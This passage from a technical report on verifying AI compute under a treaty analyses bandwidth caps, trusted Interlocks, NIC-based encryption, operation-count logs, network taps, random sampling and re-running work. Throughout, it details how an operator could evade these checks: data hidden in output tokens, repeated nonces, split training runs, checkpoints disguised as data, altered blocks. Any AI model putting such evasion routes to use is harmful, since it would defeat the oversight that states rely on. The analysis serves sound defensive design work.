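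Scher and Thiergart reply that the cap should already account for such methods. They assume that compression and less frequent exchanges together reduce communication 10,000-fold, although they acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise. Training Llama would then need 13.1 MB/s, so the 1 Mb/s cap would still make it about 100 times slower. They think further advances are unlikely to close the gap in data volume between gradients and tokens, and they expect treaty members to lower the cap as methods improve. They also think text can probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would allow a cap at least 17 times lower.

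They also consider a group that holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. In their example, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

The reply is reasonable for the hardware in the example, but faster accelerators narrow the margin. If each one could process 10,000 tokens a second, a group of 128 would need about 22 Mb/s for uncompressed text. A cap at that rate would be only about five times lower than the 105 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training of Llama. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, and Scher and Thiergart accept that some groups might have to handle only text.

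Reinforcement learning is harder to limit because much of the work is generating text. Many groups can attempt problems and send their answers to a central group that updates the model. Prime Intellect used computers in many locations to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025. The answers are small enough to send easily over a low-bandwidth link, but the updated weights are 64 GB and take about six days to send at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that bandwidth caps may not slow training much if most of the computation shifts to generating data.

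Permitted work sometimes needs more incoming bandwidth. Loading Llama through the 1 Mb/s cap would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. A group could also use these high-bandwidth periods to exchange gradients, but it would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps between them, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo test. A 10 Gb/s module would be a neater solution because it could load the model in 11 minutes, check its digest as it arrives, and keep the outgoing limit at 1 Mb/s throughout.

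The cap also depends on the size of the group and on what happens outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could reach that limit in about 226 days without outside help. The same draft suggests allowing up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place without monitoring. One such set would need about five years to reach the limit, but 100 of them, linked by an efficient low-communication method, could do it in 18 days.

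The module does not need to react quickly in normal use, because the cap is always in force, and it can lower the cap with a single command. If the module fails, no data can enter or leave the group, so users lose service, but a training run already inside the group can continue. Inspectors would therefore still need a way to stop the accelerators. They would also have to look for hidden cables and radios, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

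The body that sets the cap could cripple a rival's commercial services by setting it too low. A compromised module could also read users' requests unless the requests were encrypted all the way into the group. The inspected state can leave the agreement quickly by replacing the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart list this easy exit among the benefits of a flexible cap, but they also call the flexibility a limitation because a state whose priorities changed could break the agreement very easily.

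## The case for trusted logic on the data path

Many accelerators need more external bandwidth than a slow module can handle. Petrie and Aarne still argue for an Interlock, trusted logic that all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass through, however fast the connection.

A module beside the data path gets most of its evidence from the accelerator or its host, but an Interlock receives the data directly. It can record, encrypt or block that data while treating the accelerator as a black box, so inspectors have less need to understand or trust the accelerator's circuits. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make the design quicker to adapt to new accelerators, partly because chipmakers would have to reveal less about them.

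Connections between accelerators are also useful evidence. An accelerator in a forbidden training run of 10,000 accelerators does ordinary matrix multiplications, which may not reveal the size of the run. An Interlock can log which accelerators exchange data with the one it guards. If it also manages the session keys, it can keep unapproved accelerators out of the group.

### What a black box can hide

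*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trusted processor can rely on the data passing through it and on its own clock cycles, but may not be able to rely on what a secret or complicated accelerator reports about itself. An accelerator could therefore do undeclared work as long as the results stayed inside. To use those results elsewhere, the operator would have to get them past the Interlock, perhaps by hiding them in permitted output.

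Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate how much data could escape this way from a cluster serving a language model. Even if inspectors re-ran the work to check the output, small numerical differences would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 Mb/s, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every output. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable could remove most of the room for hidden data.

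The Interlock also has to cover every exit, including the NVLink connections, the separate network for storage and the internet, and the management network. Each of these has to pass through an Interlock, stay inside the tamper-proof enclosure or be removed.

### On the die, in the package or on the network

Petrie and Aarne consider putting an Interlock on the accelerator's die, on a chiplet (a small separate die in the same package), inside the HBM, or in a separate network component such as a NIC or switch. The closer the Interlock is to the arithmetic, the more data it has to handle and the less delay it can add.

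| Placement | Peak traffic for a Rubin GPU | What a mature-node chip could do |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | Up to 19.2 TB/s | Nothing, because the circuit shares the accelerator's process |
| Chiplet on the NVLink connections | 3 TB/s | Control faster circuits |
| Inside the HBM | 19.2 TB/s across all stacks | Sign digests of memory contents |
| NIC | 450 GB/s | Carry the traffic, using several 28 nm chips; control faster circuits at 180 nm |
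| NVLink switches | 216 TB/s for a rack of 72 | Control faster circuits |

For links that carry traffic in both directions, the traffic figures are the sum of the two. The Rubin rates are NVIDIA's reduced specifications. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* lists the earlier ones, 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. The last column is an engineering judgment based on the speeds of mature-node circuits.

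A circuit on the die has the best access to data, and an attacker would struggle to change signals that never leave the chip. Building the circuit in also prevents anyone from diverting accelerators before a separate Interlock is attached. But the circuit would then be part of the chip that rivals distrust and want it to check. Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in 2024 because outsiders could audit it more easily and chipmakers could reuse it across different accelerators.

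A chiplet could be separate in this sense and still sit close to the accelerator, but it would need many lanes. NVLink traffic of 3 TB/s, counting both directions, is 12 Tb/s each way. Carrying that at 25 Gb/s per lane would take 480 lanes on the chiplet's outward side alone, compared with 128 on Broadcom's 28 nm Tomahawk switch chip.

An Interlock inside the HBM could take snapshots of the weights and check a random part of the accelerator's calculations. Memory is also simpler than an accelerator and varies less across brands, and an operator would struggle to make a replacement. Petrie developed the idea further in a June 2025 workshop paper, *Guaranteeable memory*. Speed is again the difficulty for a mature node, because even one HBM4 stack transfers data about six times as fast as Tomahawk can receive it.

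Switches concentrate the traffic of many accelerators. Carrying all the NVLink traffic of a Rubin rack would take the capacity of 270 Tomahawk switch chips. Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, such as adding up gradients. Petrie and Aarne note that if the accelerators encrypt that data, the switch must also become a trusted node so that it can decrypt the data, do the arithmetic and encrypt the result.

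The NIC is therefore the most realistic place for a mature-node chip to carry the traffic itself, but this is barely feasible even there. A Rubin GPU's share of the rack's network bandwidth is 1,800 Gb/s in each direction. An in-line chip with 25 Gb/s lanes would need 144 of them, more than Tomahawk has, so designers would have to split the traffic between at least two chips.

### Three percent of an H100

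Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by counting operations. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The GCM part adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They multiply this by the data rate and divide by the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. For NVLink:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%

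They round this to 3% and give 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe. The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM rate of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. The correct rate, 128 GB/s, gives the 0.5% they state.

| H100 route | Operations needed per second | Share of an H100's peak | Share of the first TPU's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, 900 GB/s | 67.5 trillion | 3.4% | 73% |
| HBM, 3 TB/s | 225 trillion | 11.4% | 245% |
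| PCIe, 128 GB/s | 9.6 trillion | 0.5% | 10% |

The last column shows why these percentages don't carry over to a mature node. The traffic determines how much encryption is needed, and 3% of an H100's computing capacity is almost three-quarters of what Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could do. The same job would take more than 80,000 of the 130 nm Basilisk processors if each managed eight one-byte operations per cycle.

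The percentages can also stay low while the work grows. Encrypting a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would take 225 trillion operations a second, 3.3 times as many as for the H100. That may be just as small a percentage of the GPU's capacity, since Rubin's capacity has grown too, but a 28 nm module would have to do 3.3 times as much work.

The estimate is rough, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. The 2024 version of the proposal used 60 operations per byte without authentication, a figure taken from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude, and also estimated about 3%. Most of the H100's 8-bit capacity is in matrix-multiplication circuits, which are poorly suited to AES. Dedicated cipher cores are far more efficient, so for a 28 nm Interlock, moving the data on and off the chip is a bigger obstacle than encrypting it.

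### Replacing the NIC

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to modify. It is usually simpler than a CPU, it already sits between a server and the network, and data-center operators can replace it with one from another manufacturer. Amazon does both things the proposal needs: its Nitro cards use the NIC as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines, and it fits its own NICs to NVL72 systems.

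In addition to a trustworthy processor, Petrie and Aarne want the NIC to have:

- AES-GCM encryption at 800 Gb/s or ideally 1,600 Gb/s, or secure control over separate hardware that provides it;
- a buffer on the data path, large enough for the processor to read a small fraction of the data as it passes;
- direct memory access (DMA), which would let the NIC read the accelerator's memory without going through the host's CPU.

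Commercial hardware already meets the speed requirement. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 NIC handles up to 800 Gb/s and has programmable processors and encryption circuits. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports encryption at up to 800 Gb/s for the newer Vera Rubin racks, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that these racks encrypt every bus, including NVLink. The 2024 proposal left open whether encrypting all the links between accelerators would take too much power and board space. NVIDIA's decision to sell such a system suggests that the power and space requirements are acceptable, at least on a leading-edge process. But a rival state still can't inspect that hardware well enough to rely on it.

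These facts favor dividing the work between a fast commercial NIC, which would move and encrypt the data, and a small trusted processor, which would read the buffer and control the cipher. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement ideal because the trusted processor wouldn't have to reproduce all the NIC's high-speed logic. In an easier version, the trusted processor would only read the buffer.

The processor could then be slow. A 180 nm chip with four 2.5 Gb/s lanes could copy 1.25% of the data flowing in one direction of an 800 Gb/s link, and a 28 nm chip with eight 25 Gb/s lanes could copy 25%. The fast NIC would have to buffer the pieces chosen for copying, because data keeps arriving during the copy. Copying 4 KB at 10 Gb/s takes 3.3 microseconds, and another 330 KB arrives in that time. At the link's full rate of 100 GB/s, the 2 MiB of memory on a small 28 nm module would fill in 21 microseconds.

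### What the fast part could get wrong

Dividing the work this way puts some of the trust back into a chip that few states can make. The fast NIC has to do four things honestly:

- put an exact copy of the traffic in the buffer, and send nothing by another route;
- encrypt with the keys that the trusted processor supplies, and never use the same nonce (a number that must be unique to each message) twice with one key;
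- keep the keys secret, without leaking them through the timing or unused fields of its packets;
- stop traffic when the processor orders it to.

The second item matters because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, repeating a nonce even once could let an attacker work out a secret key. A compromised NIC could repeat one deliberately while appearing to work normally.

The trusted processor could check some of this behavior. Because it has the key, it could encrypt a copied piece itself and, if it has its own tap on the cable, compare the result with what appears there. This test could reveal a wrong key or an altered copy, but it would be much less likely to reveal a few bits leaked through packet timing or a hidden function triggered by a particular signal.

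Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid jointly trusted processors. Their gateway would sit at the edge of the data center and compute digests of everything that enters or leaves. Each party supplies some of the processors, and passive optical splitters give the other party a copy of the output to check. For example, the inspectors' processor computes the digests and the operator's processor controls when they are sent, so that neither side can hide a message in them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each party commits to a value before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

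One reason for this approach is a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues on verifying how chips are designed and made, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. That conclusion also counts against relying on one inspected chip made at a mature node, though proposals for such chips usually combine several checks.

The gateway is still only a design. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 Gb/s with programmable switches, but Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s. The gateway would also hold packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds to erase messages hidden in their timing, which takes 125 MB of buffer for each 100 Gb/s link. Chatbot users would hardly notice this delay, but it would severely slow accelerators exchanging data during training, so the approach suits the edge of a data center better than the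 links inside it.

### A tally that travels with the data

The use for an Interlock that Petrie and Aarne describe in most detail is counting the operations that went into a model. A developer could break a limit on training by splitting one large run among several clusters, or into a series of smaller runs that appear unrelated. Totals for each accelerator wouldn't reveal this, so the Interlocks would attach a log to the data itself, showing how much work each accelerator had contributed to it.

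1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to erase its memory.
2. Its Interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the Interlock puts its whole log in front.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For sources it already lists, it keeps the higher count.

The log needs a separate count for each source to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, for a total of 5,000. With separate counts, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

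When data leaves the cluster, the Interlock can sign a certificate with the full log. Petrie and colleagues describe how trusted processors could reduce such records to a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations. The Interlock could also enforce a limit by blocking an accelerator from combining results whose total would exceed it.

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the ID, 12 for the count and one bit for the source type. A million sources therefore take roughly 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but it is a heavier load for a slow module.

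| | Link at 100 GB/s | Module at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send a 30 MB log | 0.3 ms | 24 ms |
| Capacity used by 100 such logs a second | 3% | 240% |
| Time to send a 0.42 MB log, with one entry per 72-GPU rack | 4 µs | 0.33 ms |
| Capacity used by 100 such logs a second | 0.04% | 3.3% |

The log also has to be stored and merged. At one entry per cycle, merging a million entries takes 2 ms at 500 MHz and 10 ms at 100 MHz. The log does not fit in a small module's memory, and reading it once through Basilisk's external memory controller, at 124 MB/s, would take a quarter of a second.

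Petrie and Aarne suggest letting some nodes summarize the counts for a group. Treating each rack of 72 GPUs as one source would reduce a million entries to about 13,900. These would fit in 2 MiB at 28 nm but not in 80 KiB at 180 nm. Grouping by rack would also suit a NIC, which can't monitor the traffic between GPUs inside the rack, but the rack's NICs would have to share one count for all 72 GPUs.

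During a long transfer, an accelerator could keep working after the Interlock has sent the log, and add the new results to the end of the same transfer. Petrie and Aarne propose including an allowance for this work in the log and halting the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, sending 1 GB at 100 GB/s requires an allowance of 10¹³ operations, which is negligible beside a limit of 10²⁶. The error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

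The Interlock may also have to hold back incoming data until the outgoing transfer ends, so that the new data can't influence what is still being sent. Up to 1 GB could arrive during that 10 ms transfer, so a mature-node module would need external memory to store it or would have to make the senders wait.

### Work disguised as data

A developer could make the tally far too low by saving a partly trained model, bringing it back as "training data" and restarting the tally from zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect outside data and sign its digest, or the Interlock could accept only data whose digest an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded long before. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately,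 as long as the log recorded them.

A delay of a few seconds might be enough to prevent separate clusters from secretly training together, since they would have to exchange data constantly. The Interlock could impose this delay itself if it had a big enough buffer. Three seconds of traffic takes up 3.75 GB at 10 Gb/s and 300 GB at 800 Gb/s.

The log can also omit work that shaped a model indirectly. If one accelerator generates 100 answers to a problem and sends only the best, a later accelerator's log may not include the operations spent on the other 99. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at synthetic reasoning as a possible exception to their count.

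More basically, an Interlock can't count the operations inside a black box. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can get the count from the accelerator's performance counters, its power use or the programs sent to it. But the counters are only as trustworthy as the accelerator, and power readings and programs give only estimates. The Interlock could instead calculate the count as if the accelerator had run at peak speed since startup. This figure would be hard to fake but, like a count of chip-hours, it would overstate an honest developer's work.

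### Delay, retrofitting and redesign

The most obvious objection to an Interlock is that it would slow the accelerators down. Petrie and Aarne accept that latency and throughput become harder to manage closer to the accelerator's die, which is one reason to use the NIC. They also point out that AES-GCM can prepare its cipher stream before the data arrives. The circuit then only has to combine the stream with the data, which takes one clock cycle, or 2 nanoseconds at 500 MHz.

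This answers much of the objection for a single cipher circuit, but it doesn't reduce the bandwidth a module needs, because the cipher stream is as long as the data. The authentication result also arrives after the data, so a receiver has to either wait for it or risk using altered data. For an Interlock without enough computing power to encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random part of the traffic.

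Tomahawk's delay of under 400 nanoseconds suggests that a 28 nm chip could forward data fast enough for a network between racks, where a trip usually takes microseconds. That delay would be much harder to accept between an accelerator and its memory.

Fitting Interlocks to existing data centers raises other problems. The largest operators have their own network hardware and procedures, and Petrie and Aarne think replacing these would probably be possible but costly. Waiting for chipmakers to build the Interlock into accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators stopped being useful for the most advanced work. A NIC-based system could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

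A retrofitted Interlock is also easier to remove. An operator could disconnect the accelerator from it, or intercept new accelerators before anyone fitted them with one. Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure around both parts and closer supervision of the supply chain. The 2024 proposal adds that chipmakers could pair each accelerator cryptographically with one trusted processor, so that the accelerator wouldn't run without that processor. Pairing would help against both attacks, but it requires the chipmaker's cooperation, which retrofitting was partly meant to avoid.

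Finally, an Interlock may need a new design whenever accelerators get faster. Petrie and Aarne propose developing the trusted processor as an open-source block that several manufacturers could reuse in different components, with development estimated to take 10 to 40 person-years. This would address the problem well if fast commercial hardware carries the traffic, because the same slow processor could control several generations of NICs, though inspectors would still have to examine each new NIC. It would help less if a mature-node chip carries the traffic itself. The 1,600 Gb/s that Petrie and Aarne called ideal in April 2025 is already less than a Rubin GPU's share of its rack's network bandwidth.

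## The case for checking a random sample of traffic and work

A module that checks a random 0.1% of the data needs about a thousandth of the processing capacity of an Interlock that handles every byte. It can still catch large-scale cheating, as long as the operator can't predict which 0.1% it will check.

### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose a module checks each block of data with probability p, and the operator alters k blocks. Each altered block escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The module catches at least one with probability

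1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the module checks a random 0.1% of blocks and the operator alters 3,000, the chance of checking at least one altered block is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. An 800 Gb/s link carries 3,000 blocks of 4 KB in about an eighth of a millisecond. An operator who secretly sent the 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model would need nearly 500 million blocks and would almost certainly be caught. But a stolen 32-byte key fits in one block, which would go unchecked 99.9% of the time.

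Inspectors can also fix the number of checks instead of the share of records they check. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula with p as the share of false records and k as the number of checks. If 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The chance is essentially the same for ten million records as for a trillion, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the data center.

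The formula assumes that the module chooses each block independently. A module that copied one continuous second of traffic out of every thousand would also check 0.1% of the blocks. But if the operator sent all 3,000 altered blocks together, it would have about a 0.1% chance of catching them instead of 95%.

The choice of blocks also has to stay secret, because an operator who knew it in advance could behave honestly in only those blocks. The safest method is to choose them after the module has received a digest of the data, when the operator can no longer change the data. Each check also has to detect alterations reliably. If it detects an altered block only half the time, the operator can alter about 6,000 blocks before the chance of detection reaches 95%.

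*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that sampling suits treaties because a state that cheats while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. Even a 5% chance of detection each week adds up to 93% over a year. The deterrent weakens if the operator can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. According to the paper, inspectors would screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean several a day. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

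### Network taps

A network tap copies traffic from a link for later analysis. Baker and colleagues compare chip-level and server-level taps. A chip-level tap would copy what an accelerator exchanges with its memory or with other accelerators, at terabytes per second. It would be very difficult to install, because the memory shares a package with the accelerator and NVLink, which connects accelerators, is proprietary. A server-level tap would copy traffic at a NIC or network switch, at around 100 GB/s. This equipment follows more open standards and is easier to replace, but a tap there would miss the traffic inside the server.

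Storing everything is impractical at either level. Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for a Rubin GPU and shows how much a 0.1% sample would help.

| Route | Time to fill 1 TB with all traffic | Time to fill 1 TB with a 0.1% sample | Data rate of the sample | Lanes to receive the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
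| HBM, 19.2 TB/s | 0.05 seconds | 52 seconds | 154 Gb/s | 7 at 28 nm, 62 at 180 nm |
| NVLink, 3 TB/s | 0.3 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 24 Gb/s | 1 at 28 nm, 10 at 180 nm |
| NIC, 450 GB/s | 2.2 seconds | 37 minutes | 3.6 Gb/s | 1 at 28 nm, 2 at 180 nm |

Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure in which taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves each accelerator, including its kernels. Trusted chips then re-run some of the kernels to confirm that the accelerator's instructions do what its maker says. The inspectors' software must also determine whether the kernels and data came only from the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the trusted chips also need the keys.

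Sampling the traffic on each link is much safer than leaving some links untapped, since an operator could move all the forbidden traffic to the untapped links. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

### Reading the whole link to keep a little of it

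The sample rates in the table don't include extracting the sample. Sampling reduces processing and storage, but some circuit still has to receive the link at full speed. A receiver can't pick one packet in a thousand out of a 100 Gb/s lane by running a thousand times slower, because it has to follow the whole signal to find where each packet begins.

An optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fiber into a second fiber. It contains no logic and needs no power, so inspectors have little to examine. But the copy arrives at the full rate, too fast for a 28 nm receiver. The splitter also weakens the original signal, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists the possible need for amplifiers as an open question. Inspectors could share one fast receiver among many fibers by using an optical circuit switch, which redirects light without reading it. The receiver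 would then get long stretches of traffic from one fiber at a time, so the checks would be less independent.

Links within a rack are mostly copper, which can't be split passively, so a tap has to decode the electrical signal and send it on. Cankaya notes that at 224 Gb/s per lane, the tap may have to make up for a loss of 45 dB, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of the signal's power. Retimers, chips that restore weakened signals on copper links, already do this, but current ones add about 60 nanoseconds each, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied signal.

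A switch already decodes every packet, so it can mirror selected packets to a spare port without delaying the others. For NVLink, this would require a modified switch chip from NVIDIA. Cankaya expects the change to take up little space on the chip, but estimates that manufacturing could not start for at least a year. Inspectors would also have to trust that the switch copies packets correctly and does not reveal which ones it selected.

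A separate fast front end could do the same job without the switch maker's help, at least on optical links. It would receive the full copy from a splitter and pass selected packets to the slow module. To prevent later substitutions, the front end could hash every 4 KB block as it arrives and send the digests to the module, which would only then choose which blocks to receive in full. An 800 Gb/s link would produce 6.25 Gb/s of digests, which three 180 nm lanes can carry. With a hash tree, a single 32-byte digest could cover a whole batch of blocks.

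The front end could still hash false data from the start. *A system overview* proposes building taps from several devices with different supply chains and comparing their digests, which would expose a false digest unless all the devices were compromised.

Chips made at 28 nm could hash traffic fast enough to keep up with one direction of an 800 Gb/s link. Cankaya and colleagues report 34 Gb/s for one SHA-3 core on a Virtex-7, a reprogrammable 28 nm chip, so 24 such cores could hash 816 Gb/s. A newer chip would probably have to convert the link's fast lanes first.

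Every block also has to remain available until the module selects its sample. At the edge of a data center, the operator can store everything. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving a language model would send out at most 1,260 PB a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Inside the data center, a single 800 Gb/s link running at full speed would carry 3,150 PB a year in one direction. There, the module would have to select blocks while they were still in a buffer, and the front end would discard the rest. Cankaya estimates that optical taps inside a data center would add 0.2–1.5% to its total cost, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the edge.

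### Authenticating a few blocks in secret

Petrie and Aarne's fallback for an Interlock that can't authenticate all its traffic also relies on sampling. The sender and receiver protect a secret selection of blocks.

1. When two flexHEG devices connect, they use public-key cryptography to share a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks will carry a real authentication tag. For example, the sender could draw a number between 0 and 2N, skip that many blocks, authenticate the next one and draw again.
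3. The sender attaches a tag to every block, but most of the tags are fake.
4. The receiver checks a random part of the real tags.

The sender skips an average of N blocks at a time, so it does about 1/N of the usual authentication work. If N is 100, the sender has to authenticate about 8 Gb/s of data on an 800 Gb/s link, which a single AES-GCM core at 100 MHz could handle. Another circuit would still have to insert the tags at the link's full speed.

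Checking only some of the real tags reduces the work further. It also prevents an attacker from using a spare flexHEG device to learn which blocks are safe to alter. If the receiver checks one real tag in ten, it checks about 0.1% of all blocks, so an attacker could alter about 1,000 blocks on average before the receiver caught one. The cryptographic circuit has to run constantly, because pauses in its activity could reveal which tags are fake.

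This saving requires sending the data unencrypted, so anyone who taps the cable can read it. The scheme also can't guarantee that every altered block will be caught. An attacker would gain little by altering a few blocks of gradients but could hide a violation by altering one operation count, so Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating such high-priority blocks. They warn that partial authentication makes the system's guarantees much harder to reason about. Even a real tag shows only that a block arrived unchanged, not that the accelerator computed it correctly.

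### Re-running work on a trusted cluster

Inspectors can check the computation itself by repeating part of it on a trusted cluster. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply the computers and guard them against tampering, while the operator supervises their use and limits what information leaves the room. A cluster of 100 accelerators could re-run 0.1% of the work of an operator with 100,000 of the same type. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

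Inspectors may not want to use the operator's type of accelerator, because a hidden function in the chip could falsify the re-run too. The alternatives are expensive. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as running it, so emulating one second of work would cost as much as almost three hours of normal running. Emulation is so expensive that it is practical only for very small samples.

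*A system overview* instead proposes that fast machines repeat the work while small, simple devices hash the results, compare them and control what leaves the room. Those small devices could be mature-node modules. The paper also proposes repeating the work on several different kinds of machines, so that one compromised supplier couldn't falsify all the results.

Smaller pieces of work would suit a slow checker better. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that divides a model's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between them, and gives the customer digests of those values. The customer later selects a range of layers and training steps. A protected processor confirms that the stored values match the digests, then repeats the selected part of the computation.

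Random re-runs can miss a false segment in a record that is otherwise genuine. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who joins the records of two training runs and presents them as one. If the record has 1,000 segments and only the one at the join is false, re-running ten segments has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights, works better.

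A developer can also submit deceptive code whose results a re-run would reproduce. For example, "training" code might overwrite the weights with results hidden in the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and checking that the code has the normal structure of training. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on such defenses.

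### Rechecking one processing block out of 192

Petrie and Aarne's target of one Blackwell processing block in 192 matches the block count of the largest workstation chip of that generation. The B200, a data-center version, uses 148 blocks, so one block is about 0.5% of the workstation chip or 0.7% of the B200. The B200's peak is about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1/192 of that is about 23 trillion. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could do four times as many.

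The number formats are a bigger obstacle for an integer-only design like the TPU, because developers run Blackwell mostly with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. At 16 bits, the target is about 12 trillion operations a second. To reach it, a 28 nm module at 700 MHz would need 8,400 floating-point circuits, taking up very roughly 20 mm². A 180 nm module at 100 MHz would need 59,000 circuits, covering thousands of square millimeters, too much for one chip.

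Getting the inputs to the module is harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose the module rechecks a patch of 128 × 128 numbers in a matrix product, where each number is the sum of 8,192 products. This takes 268 million operations, or 23 microseconds at the target rate. The inputs come to 4.2 MB, so delivering them in that time requires 183 GB/s, or 59 lanes at 25 Gb/s. The module would need little memory, though, because it could process the inputs as they arrived and store only 64 KiB of running totals.

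A much slower module could still catch widespread faking. With eight 25 Gb/s lanes, a 28 nm module could check about 6,000 patches a second, or 0.07% of what a B200 can compute at its 16-bit peak. It would have a 95% chance of catching an accelerator that faked 4,200 patches, which is half a millisecond of work. A 180 nm module with 100 floating-point circuits could check only 75 patches a second, but if 1% of the patches were false, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one within about four seconds. Algebraic checks could reduce the arithmetic further.

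These calculations assume that the module receives the real inputs and chooses its patches only after the accelerator has committed to the results. Accelerators soon overwrite most intermediate results, so they would have to keep copies until the module had chosen. Copying and hashing the results would both slow the accelerators down.

### When honest results differ

If an honest re-run produces exactly the same bits, a slow module can compare the results using two 32-byte digests. But computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPUs often change the order depending on how many requests they are processing together.

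*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a language model's answers can vary significantly with BF16, even when the model always picks the most likely next token. Using 32-bit numbers made the answers almost perfectly repeatable but required more computing resources.

Exact repetition on fixed hardware has since become much more practical. In 2025, He and Thinking Machines Lab developed kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted this approach. The LLM-42 system instead generates tokens in the usual way, replays them with a fixed order of additions,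 and redoes any that don't match before releasing them to the user. Only requests that need exact repetition require the extra computation.

*Vosti* (2026) describes a system that produces identical bits even when the server groups requests differently or reuses earlier results. Its speed is comparable to that of ordinary serving software when most of the work is generating text. An operator using such a system would have less excuse for a mismatch. *EigenAI* (2026) similarly argues for exact results, because without them the two sides can't resolve a dispute by simply checking whether their results match.

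*DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary where operators use different types of GPU or their own kernels. Such checks can be strict. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of 0.1 bits of hidden data per token on a check with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If that rate applied to each check, a million checks a day would raise about 100 false alarms. The module would also have to compare the numbers rather than their digests, because slightly different numbers have unrelated digests.

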